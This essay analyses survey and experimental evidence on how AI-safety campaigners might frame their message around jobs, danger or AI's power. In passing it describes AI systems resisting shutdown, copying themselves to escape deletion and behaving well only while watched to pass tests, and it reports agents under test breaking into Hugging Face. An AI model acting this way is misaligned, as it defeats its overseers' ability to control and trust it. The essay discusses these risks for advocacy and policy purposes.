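Other experiments disagree on whether fear for jobs makes people want to restrain AI or to compensate its victims. Battiston and colleagues describe a study by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews a study by Gallego and others, which similarly found that information about technological risks to jobs raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.

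These are the best results for an advocate who wants to turn concern about jobs into support for safety measures, but other studies are less encouraging. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that news about technology and jobs had only modest average effects on support for regulation, although people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. In earlier experiments by Zhang, neither general nor job-specific information about automation changed policy views.

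In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. That group became no more afraid for their own jobs. They were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it, but more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers think people who found AI useful expected to benefit from it and wanted the government to help those who would not. If that is right, a jobs message could become more of a welfare message as more people use AI. But the study used a 2023 model, and workers who see a current system do most of a week's work may be more worried.

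A bleak enough message may even put people off politics. ScienceBlog reports a British experiment in which 1,202 people imagined a future where AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or the reverse. Those who imagined job losses trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with AI. Battiston and colleagues found no such drop in willingness after their pessimistic statement, possibly because it included a politician's promise to address the problem. That would be a reason to name a remedy alongside the threat, which makes the choice of remedy very important.

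### A new job, health care and a home

A jobs message leads most naturally to economic remedies. For example, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, presents AI as one more threat to people who already think the economy favours the rich. In a survey of 6,594 people on 11 March, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

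The 56 percent is probably inflated. Only 52 percent of the same respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year for any reason. That figure should include everyone worried about losing a job to AI, so mentioning AI seems to have added a few points. The gap between 79 and 56 percent is still large enough to suggest that more people worry about the lack of a plan than about an imminent layoff.

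Blue Rose's respondents put helping workers who lose their jobs to AI ahead of incentives for American companies to keep innovating, by 58 percent to 20. Fifty-four percent wanted the government to make sure there were new, well-paid jobs for these workers, while 17 percent preferred direct income support. To pay for such a programme, 49 percent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27 percent chose a tax on large fortunes.

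The deck turns these preferences into a sample video script. The speaker warns that AI will put everyone's job at risk and offers an "American Stability Plan". Anybody who loses a job to AI would get another one, with income protected up to $250,000. Health care would be guaranteed with no premiums, and nobody willing to work would lose their home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The script does not mention testing, incident reporting or any other safety measure, although the public has fears beyond job loss. In a January survey, which the deck also reports, 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, and 17 percent expected it to be mostly beneficial.

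Blue Rose Research left safety out partly because it thinks too much discussion of AI is about timelines, regulation and policy details, when voters mainly want to know who is looking out for them. It also had a different goal. Its evidence for populist messages about AI comes from tests of more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026, which measured support for Democrats. Videos in this style raised that support more than videos on other topics, but this does not show that they would persuade anyone to support safety testing. Such a video could even do harm, because mandatory testing currently has equal support in both parties, and a message that works by attracting people to one party might end that.

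If Congress passed the whole plan, a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI would get a new one and keep her health insurance and her house. The jobs campaign would have won, but the company that made the software could still release its next model without testing whether the model would help someone build a weapon or would resist being shut down. The bookkeeper would also have less reason to stay angry. The journalist Jasmine Sun expects public anger at AI to keep finding an outlet until people feel they will share in its gains, according to the summary of a June interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). If she is right, a good enough settlement would end the anger that safety advocates had hoped to use.

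The main tradeoff in leading with jobs is that the message reaches people who would ignore a warning about extinction, but politicians can satisfy them without making AI any safer. Compensation is also easier for politicians to offer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar have proposed taxing the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Such a tax might slow AI slightly by making it more expensive, but that would be a side effect, and companies could pay it and continue as before.

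Some advocates hope for spillover, in which rules adopted to address everyday harms also reduce catastrophic risk. The experiments by Anelli and Gallego give that hope some support, since people worried about work can favour restrictions when offered them. An advocate using the jobs framing would therefore need to include a restriction in the message from the start. "AI companies should pay for the jobs they destroy" suggests a tax. "Nobody should release a system that can replace whole professions before an independent body has examined it" comes closer because it calls for review before release, although an audience worried about jobs may expect the reviewers to count jobs rather than look for dangerous behaviour.

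### Could labour unrest win a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred think that fear for jobs could achieve much more than compensation. They start from a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested that humanity might have to ban research into advanced AI in order to survive, and that AI accidents could persuade people to support the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred keep the goal and replace the accidents with unemployment. Their argument has six steps:

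1. Preventing an existential catastrophe may require a ban on research into advanced AI, either permanently or until researchers know how to make it safe.
2. Governments will not adopt such a ban and keep enforcing it without strong, lasting public pressure, and people will not apply the pressure until they can see AI doing harm.
3. Accidents are an unreliable source of pressure. Companies can explain a small one as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system may behave well until it is too powerful to stop.
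4. Rapid automation would be harder to explain away. Workers need time to find new jobs or retrain, and many may see no point in training for work that AI will soon do as well.
5. Displaced workers would be angry, labour movements would coordinate them across borders, and threatened businesses would join them.
6. This coalition would demand that AI stay at a level where it cannot endanger more jobs, and the freeze would incidentally prevent anybody from building systems that could end humanity.

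Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody in the coalition would have to believe in existential risk, but that is also the reason to doubt its last step. A truck driver wants to keep AI out of the truck, and a law requiring a human driver would do that without restricting research laboratories. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves explain that limits on deployment are not enough, because investors could keep funding research while they worked to overturn the limits, and society would then face much more powerful systems all at once. They use this point against people who would rather slow automation down now, but it applies equally to a labour movement that stops campaigning once it has won protection at work.

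There is little sign so far of the anger the argument depends on. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) review studies that find no systematic backlash against machines, and report that workers still blame trade and immigration for their economic insecurity. They also note that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which focused on technological unemployment, failed to attract broad support. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes negative feeling about AI from a backlash with concrete demands for punitive policies, and argues that Americans are still some way from such a backlash.

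Sterri and Skjelbred could accept all of this, because they expect mobilization only after a rapid shock. If displacement is gradual, they argue, some workers find jobs in new sectors, politicians manage the rest with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills. So studies of slow automation do not refute them, but their strategy depends on a shock that has not happened.

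#### Making automation faster

If only a rapid shock will do, Sterri and Skjelbred write, advocates might in the short run support policies that speed up automation and oppose those that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. They write that "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". Once enough people had lost their jobs or expected to, advocates would turn their anger into a demand for a ban. An advocate who followed this advice would have to oppose something like the American Stability Plan because it might soften the shock.

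Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it may be wrong to cause or allow serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. They reply that automation is a more acceptable way to harm people than an AI accident. Business ethics generally allows a firm to replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, largely because automation benefits almost everybody in the long run. This reply is weak because those long-run benefits are supposed to justify the harm, and the plan is to use the harm to bring about a ban on AI before most of them arrive. The motive also matters. A firm automates to produce something more cheaply, whereas advocates of this plan would want workers to suffer because their suffering is politically useful.

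Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could also make catastrophe more likely. Some skilled people who had lost their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities. Economic turmoil could bring authoritarian or fascist governments to power, which would be less likely to cooperate on an international ban. It could also raise tensions between countries and increase the risk of nuclear war. But they argue that slowing automation is not feasible before workers face a clear threat, and would be dangerous because research would continue during a temporary limit on deployment. They conclude that advocates need enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and that there is room to speed up adoption for a considerable time because businesses have adopted AI slowly.

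That reply assumes somebody can control how much disruption automation causes. Advocates have little influence over how fast companies automate and would have none over how voters reacted. An angry electorate might well choose a government that blamed immigrants instead. The case against slowing automation also doesn't justify accelerating it, since an advocate could do neither and campaign directly for the research ban.

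Another objection is that dangerous AI may arrive before mass unemployment, because integrating a system into thousands of businesses takes longer than building it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that widespread automation should come first, because advanced AI requires enormous investment and investors want to see profits, so companies have to sell useful products along the way. The events of 2026 do not fit this very well. By September, the public was already hearing warnings about rogue AI agents, while national statistics showed no wave of layoffs. Investors can also pay for years of development if they expect profits later.

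The strategy may defeat itself. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that workers are unlikely to trust organizers who did nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that some advocates would have to accelerate automation while others built the coalition against it. They leave open whether this could work without becoming publicly known, and publishing the plan in a journal made secrecy harder. A ban led by labour might also stigmatize AI safety research, though they hope unions would learn to distinguish it from research into making AI more powerful.

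An advocate could build a coalition with unions without the acceleration, by helping them protect their members now and openly asking them to support limits on the most advanced research as well. The unions might refuse, but they would know what they were being asked to support.

### What the labour data allow a campaigner to say

A message about jobs also has to match what is happening to jobs. In the first half of 2026, between 30 and 40 percent of American workers used AI at work. Yet job postings and layoffs in the occupations most exposed to generative AI showed no statistically significant response to its spread. Employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. AI may already be affecting young people. Antoniades and colleagues cite evidence that it has made some firms more reluctant to hire for entry-level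 positions, but they also cite research that found no systematic evidence of widespread job loss.

AI also creates jobs, and their own study looks at the political effect. They compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and found that growth in demand for AI workers raised the Democratic share of the vote. They attribute this partly to moderates rewarding the party in power for a better local economy, and partly to educated workers moving in. The study covers the early years of the boom and measures AI hiring, so it cannot show what happens when AI starts to replace people on a large scale.

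Workers expect worse than the data show. The average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That is about the same as the actual risk of losing a job from any cause over a similar period, so for workers to be right, AI alone would have to put about as many people out of work as all causes combined do now. The fear is greater among people who use AI for more hours a week, and it is concentrated among those who use it for the core of their work, such as programming, rather than for drafting, so it does not come only from the news. These people may be noticing effects that have yet to appear in the statistics.

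Economists expect work to decline, but more slowly than campaign scripts suggest. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for a March 2026 study. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. The median forecast for 2050 is 55.0 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 59.2 percent if it progresses slowly. Faster AI therefore accounts for only about four points of the fall. The pessimistic end of the range for 2030 is 54.7 percent, also assuming rapid progress.

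Blue Rose's script opens with the claim that "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and the deck gives no source for it. The economists' figures are not directly comparable, because they measure labour force participation, which still includes people who lose a job and look for another. But even near the bottom of the range in the economists' fastest scenario, participation falls from 62.6 to 54.7 percent, or by about an eighth. Campaigners should not use the 75 percent figure.

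Campaigners can say, based on the evidence, that AI can already do parts of many jobs, that it may be making it harder for young people to get started in some fields, and that nobody knows how quickly the effects will spread. They can also fairly say that the government has no agreed plan for large-scale job losses, a worry that 79 percent of Blue Rose's respondents shared. The evidence does not support claims that AI has caused mass unemployment, or that a particular listener will probably be out of work next year.

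Exaggerating job losses would be risky even for a campaigner who cared only about winning. In randomized experiments by Arntz and colleagues, telling people about scientific findings that automation had no net effect on employment reduced their concern on average. An industry spokesman can use 2026 employment statistics in the same way against anyone who claims that the layoffs have already happened. A warning that job losses may come, and that there is no plan for them, is much harder to rebut with those statistics.

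## The danger framing: a direct reason for safety measures, if people believe it

A campaigner who leads with danger has already given the reason for safety measures. If a company's next model might help someone make a pathogen, an independent body should test for that before release. If the model might keep running after its operators try to switch it off, the company should have to show that the off switch works.

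However, belief in the danger may add little support for measures that most people already favor. In message tests by the research firm Engagious (2026), respondents backed six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Belief probably matters more for a pause, which would be costly and still divides voters. It may also lead voters to give AI a higher priority, because someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to rank AI above grocery prices.

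The danger framing is difficult to use because the harm is unfamiliar. Most people know of machines escaping control only from films, so campaigners have to overcome that association before people will take the idea seriously.

### Extinction, loss of control and misuse

A warning about danger can be about loss of control, misuse or extinction. The first two are ways AI could do harm, and extinction is the worst result either could have. In a loss-of-control message, the system acts against its operators' wishes, for example by copying itself to outside computers so that the operators cannot delete it. In a misuse message, a person uses AI to do harm. A campaigner can give either warning without mentioning extinction.

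More people believe in the risk of losing control of AI than in the risk of extinction. Android Central reports that in a Yahoo/YouGov poll in late 2025, 63 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, and 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The second figure is high for a claim that campaigners often treat as unbelievable. But respondents who call something "somewhat likely" may be thinking of the distant future and may not worry about it much.

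The difference may be larger among conservatives. In the March Fox News poll, most very conservative voters feared that AI would take control of humans. In September, only 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The polls used different questions and defined their groups differently, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a campaigner speaking to conservatives should talk about control and leave extinction out of the opening.

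Misuse is even easier to imagine, because everybody knows that criminals and terrorists exist. This may be why, when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, more respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity than chose autonomous agents. The disadvantage is that a listener can blame the criminal and not the developer. Somebody who worries only about misuse might be satisfied if companies checked their customers' identities, and might see no need to require a way to shut AI systems down.

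"Losing control of AI" also has an everyday meaning that safety advocates do not intend. When Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, complained that he could not control where AI was going, he meant that he had no influence over it. That would be true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A campaigner can get a listener to agree with the phrase and discover later that the listener wanted a say over employers and technology companies. "The company that built it could not stop it" is longer but harder to misunderstand.

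Each claim also supports different measures. Misuse is a reason to test whether a model gives out dangerous knowledge, and loss of control is a reason to test whether it obeys and to require a way to shut it down. The risk of extinction is the strongest reason for a pause or a treaty, since only an enormous harm would justify giving up so much, but inspectors can't tell from that risk alone what to look for.

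### Three alleged barriers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that much of the public may be incapable of engaging with warnings of extinction, because people avoid thoughts of death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with anything that lacks a personal reference point. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies applies to AI. They infer it from research on other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer care.

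#### Avoiding thoughts of death

The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by holding more firmly to their existing worldview and playing down whatever reminded them. If the theory is right, people may notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss its claim.

But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also recommends messages about children, and its main evidence for them is the public's strong response to news of teenagers' suicides, which is also about death. Its list of works that successfully mobilized the public includes *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the film's success by noting that people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many had seen bombed cities themselves. That may be why nuclear war felt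 real to them, but the reminder of their own deaths did not stop them from engaging. Reluctance to think about death therefore cannot be much of a barrier by itself. Some people surely do recoil from the subject, but in the experiments on AI warnings described below, people on average became more inclined to believe in the risk.

#### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and most people guess far less. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to grasp how fast AI could advance if it sped up its own development, and that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of that process, therefore feel unrealistic.

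There is some sign of this bias in public opinion. A slight majority of Americans said in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, though this also shows that they had noticed the speed. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Most people therefore already accept that AI will become extremely capable, although they may expect it to happen later than safety advocates do. The bias is a problem mainly for messages that depend on the speed of progress. People can understand a warning that an existing model could help an attacker without predicting how fast AI will improve.

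#### Lacking a personal reference point

The remaining barrier, that people can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives, is the most plausible. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* adds supporting evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, both in 2023, had no comparable effect.

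This evidence has limits. The psychological finding is about memory and does not by itself show that people will not act on what they cannot relate to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilization. The theory also fits badly with one of the two audiences they recommend, the "World Guardians", whom they estimate at 31.2 million people across the five countries they surveyed. These people are fairly affluent and socially progressive, and they vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, although they feel that their own jobs are relatively safe. They evidently act on problems outside their own lives, so a danger message might suit them well.

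The lack of personal reference points is also a better explanation for inaction than for disbelief, since around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, according to the same paper. A simpler explanation for the absence of a mass movement may be that advocates rarely asked the public for anything. Existential-risk messages came last in the paper's own message test, but that result cannot show which barrier, if any, was responsible.

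### What extinction headlines change

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on danger messages. Their three preregistered survey experiments tested the "distraction hypothesis", the argument by critics of the AI safety field that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

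Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

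Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed some of these ratings. The P values account for the large number of hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
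| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
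| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to one person in four moving up a step, a respectable change for five headlines, though the result on the ten-point scale was not significant.

Ratings of immediate harm did not fall consistently. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where people thought immediate harms would have less impact. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and it did not appear in the larger third study. An advocate who warns about extinction is therefore unlikely to make people care less about bias or job loss.

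Participants in the third study rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks. Campaigners may therefore be wrong to assume that people will put extinction above every other concern because it is so much worse. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely, and as more within AI's capability, even after reading the existential-risk headlines.

The experiments are less informative about mobilization. Hoes and Gilardi call their result an increase in concern, but on the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. A person could give a high rating and still feel calm. In the earlier studies, they also asked about AI policies and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's text gives no results for these. Each person took part only once, so the experiments cannot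 show whether the effect lasted.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result, which comes from an experiment on individuals, leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts institutions by diverting funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has limited time, so a hearing on rogue AI could replace one on biased hiring software even if voters cared as much as before about bias. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that this usually happens, but allows that some distraction is possible when a message is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly plays down present harms. Campaigners can easily avoid all three features.

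### Fear, hope and support for rules

Campaigners who warn of catastrophe also have to decide how frightening to be. To test different approaches, a master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of human control. One focused only on the risks, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

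The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. It raised the share who gave existential risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, from 2 to 9 percent, and cut the share who gave it the lowest, 1, to a third of the control group's. Readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, and this offset some of its effect. The lower credibility slightly supports the argument about defensive dismissal, though doubting an article is a milder reaction than refusing to think about it.

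Support for regulation followed a different pattern. The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher after all three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Its analysis suggests that people need to believe that rules would work. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. People who felt more afraid were also more supportive, whichever article they had read.

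The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less. This makes sense, because people who believe that researchers are solving the problem have less reason to stop them. Both the frightening article and the hopeful one slightly increased people's intentions to read and talk about AI risk.

The student calls the work highly imperfect and admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain any difference in the results. The results are a reason to try a frightening version of the danger message when arguing for a pause, and a version that explains how testing would prevent the catastrophe when arguing for a testing law.

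Fear can also turn into dread, which may be less useful for building support. A British study of 418 people found that those who felt fearful about climate change were more supportive of climate policies, while those who felt dread were less supportive. The study measured feelings people already had, so it cannot show that a message producing dread would reduce support. The finding is consistent with the idea that people want rules when they think rules can still help.

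### A longer argument, in person

A headline or a short article gives people little chance to object. At a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for extinction risk made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

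The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher estimate afterwards, six gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one.

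People who had heard little about the subject changed most. Of the 15 in that group, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but if the pattern is real, a full argument persuades newcomers more than people who already know the objections.

This audience was unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates asked the same question in 2024. The attendees' initial median estimate of 50 percent was far above the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not tell the researchers to assume unimpeded development.

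The study also had no control group, and about half of the audience did not complete both surveys. Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have given higher estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. Soares had an interest in the result as the speaker, a co-author of the book and a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure, and say they don't know whether the result would hold for other speakers or audiences. The event is evidence that an hour of argument can move interested people a little further, but it doesn't show that the same talk would persuade people who didn't want to come. Nobody asked the attendees to support a law or take any other action.

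### Did the incidents of 2026 make the danger believable?

Until recently, campaigners who warned about loss of control had to ask people to imagine it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave campaigners a real example of AI agents doing harm outside a test. But the incident was far less severe than extinction, and companies can describe such an incident as a fault they have fixed.

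Some evidence suggests that extinction from AI became more believable during 2026, at least to liberals. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Concern does not seem to have risen steadily in between, since only 36 percent of all Americans were concerned in late 2024, according to a YouGov survey that MarketingProfs reported.

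Part of the increase may be very recent. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned that some technology might end the human race. Since AI is a technology, concern about AI alone should not have been higher than that. By September, concern about AI was 61 percent among liberals. This is only a hint that concern rose after the spring, because liberals and Democrats are different groups, and naming AI may bring more fears to mind than asking about technology in general.

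Even if it did, the incidents may not be the reason. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey in the last week of June, shows that general concern about AI in daily life was already rising before the break-in. Politics may also be a cause. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. By August 2026 the two parties' figures had almost exactly reversed, while overall confidence was still 46 percent. If the incidents themselves had persuaded people, confidence should probably have fallen in both parties.

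The messenger may also matter. When Engagious tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe, liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Many of the warnings that accompanied the incidents also came from the AI industry, so conservatives might respond better to a description of what the agents did than to a list of alarmed executives.

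A Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults in mid-September, just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell how much of this concern was new. People give much calmer answers to other questions. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people were optimistic about AI and tended to disagree with extreme negative statements about it.

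The Politico poll also shows that belief in the danger does not always lead to support for the strongest measure. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but 48 percent wanted to pause development, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent did not know. Seventeen percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought destruction almost certain, yet 58 percent of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. By then the parties' leaders had given people other reasons to choose a side. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Donald Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

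## The power framing: fear of a capable technology, or a wish to own it

Trump wants to lead the AI race because he believes AI will be enormously powerful, and the people who want a ban believe the same. The basic difficulty with the power framing is that when a campaigner opens with how much AI can do, listeners may find it attractive instead of alarming.

### The step that power messages leave out

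The argument from AI's power to restraint has three steps:

1. AI is very capable, or soon will be.
2. A very capable technology is frightening when nobody can reliably control it, and nobody can reliably control advanced AI.
3. Governments should therefore restrain it.

Power messages often stop after step 1. The protester whose sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH" presumably believed step 2, but the sign didn't state it. Most people would not assume it, because they do not usually fear things just for being capable. They board airliners calmly, for example, because somebody knows how to fly them.

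If the campaigner leaves out step 2, listeners add a step of their own, and their conclusion depends on what they add.

| What the listener adds to "AI will be very powerful" | What the listener concludes |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably control it. | Hold it back until somebody can. |
| Whoever has it first will dominate everyone else. | Make sure that our side has it first. |
| Its owners will become very rich. | Invest in it. |
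| A few people will own it. | Tax them, supervise them or break up their companies. |

Making step 1 more vivid does not help, because it strengthens all four conclusions. If AI gives its owner a decisive advantage and the owner can control it, a country has good reason to race its rivals to get it.

There is little direct evidence on what people conclude from a message about capability alone. The closest evidence is probably Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which forecasts of automation raised concern slightly but did not change policy preferences.

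### Hearing "powerful" and missing "dangerous"

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, described how a well-meant message about AI risk can go wrong. In his example, someone wants to convince a friend that AI could become very powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend will not care about the danger without first believing in the power, so the speaker starts with the power. But that claim is also easier to understand. The friend accepts it, never quite takes in the danger, and sets out to help the right country or company build powerful AI first.

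Karnofsky calls the friend's view the "competition" frame, which focuses on whether the right or the wrong people will build AI first. The speaker had meant to convey the "caution" frame, in which everybody could lose. Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he does not describe them, so readers cannot judge how often it happens or whether the message caused it. He worries most about people in and around government, especially in national security, because he thinks they are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

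His warning also applies to vague versions of the danger framing, since anything dangerous to the world must be powerful. Several governments want more nuclear weapons even though they know the weapons are dangerous. Calling AI dangerous encourages caution only if listeners understand that the danger extends to the people who build it.

#### What Karnofsky would say instead

Karnofsky does not want advocates to stop talking about AI. He rejects the argument that raising awareness has done more harm than good by attracting investment. He thinks that without those efforts there might be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would be preparing for it.

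He would rather have advocates explain that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could end up in conflict with all humans. This gives people a reason to move slowly and cooperate, because building it first would not protect anyone. He also wants people to know that an AI system might behave well only while humans could catch or stop it, and to expect companies to demonstrate safety before releasing a powerful system. That last message leads directly to a law requiring tests, but a deceptive model could pass those tests and still be dangerous.

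He also suggests praising research on making AI safe. That could give the excited friend in his example something to do about AI other than help build it faster.

Karnofsky took precautions of this kind in his earlier series, which argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He raised the problem of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he expected people who came to him to treat the subject in more depth. He says he is not sure he got all the tradeoffs right.

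He wants listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, so he prefers repeated contact with people who already know the speaker to a post that goes viral. This is good advice for someone with a newsletter, but a campaign that needs millions of voters cannot have a long conversation with each of them.

#### Objections from his readers

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where Karnofsky posted the piece, disagreed about how much explanation a message needs. One reader, freedomandutility, thought three sentences would do: AI could be very powerful, building it too quickly could be dangerous, and society should therefore fund a lot of safety research before anyone invents it. In this reader's view, more detail would only slow the message down. This version usefully names a remedy, though a listener could still decide to fund the research and race to build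 AI as well.

Lizka, who selected the post for the forum's front page, shared Karnofsky's concern and had seen people accidentally spread the idea that AI will be powerful. But she distinguished dumbing an argument down from distilling it, which keeps the key points and makes them accessible. By that standard, "the company that built it could not stop it" is a good short message because it keeps step 2.

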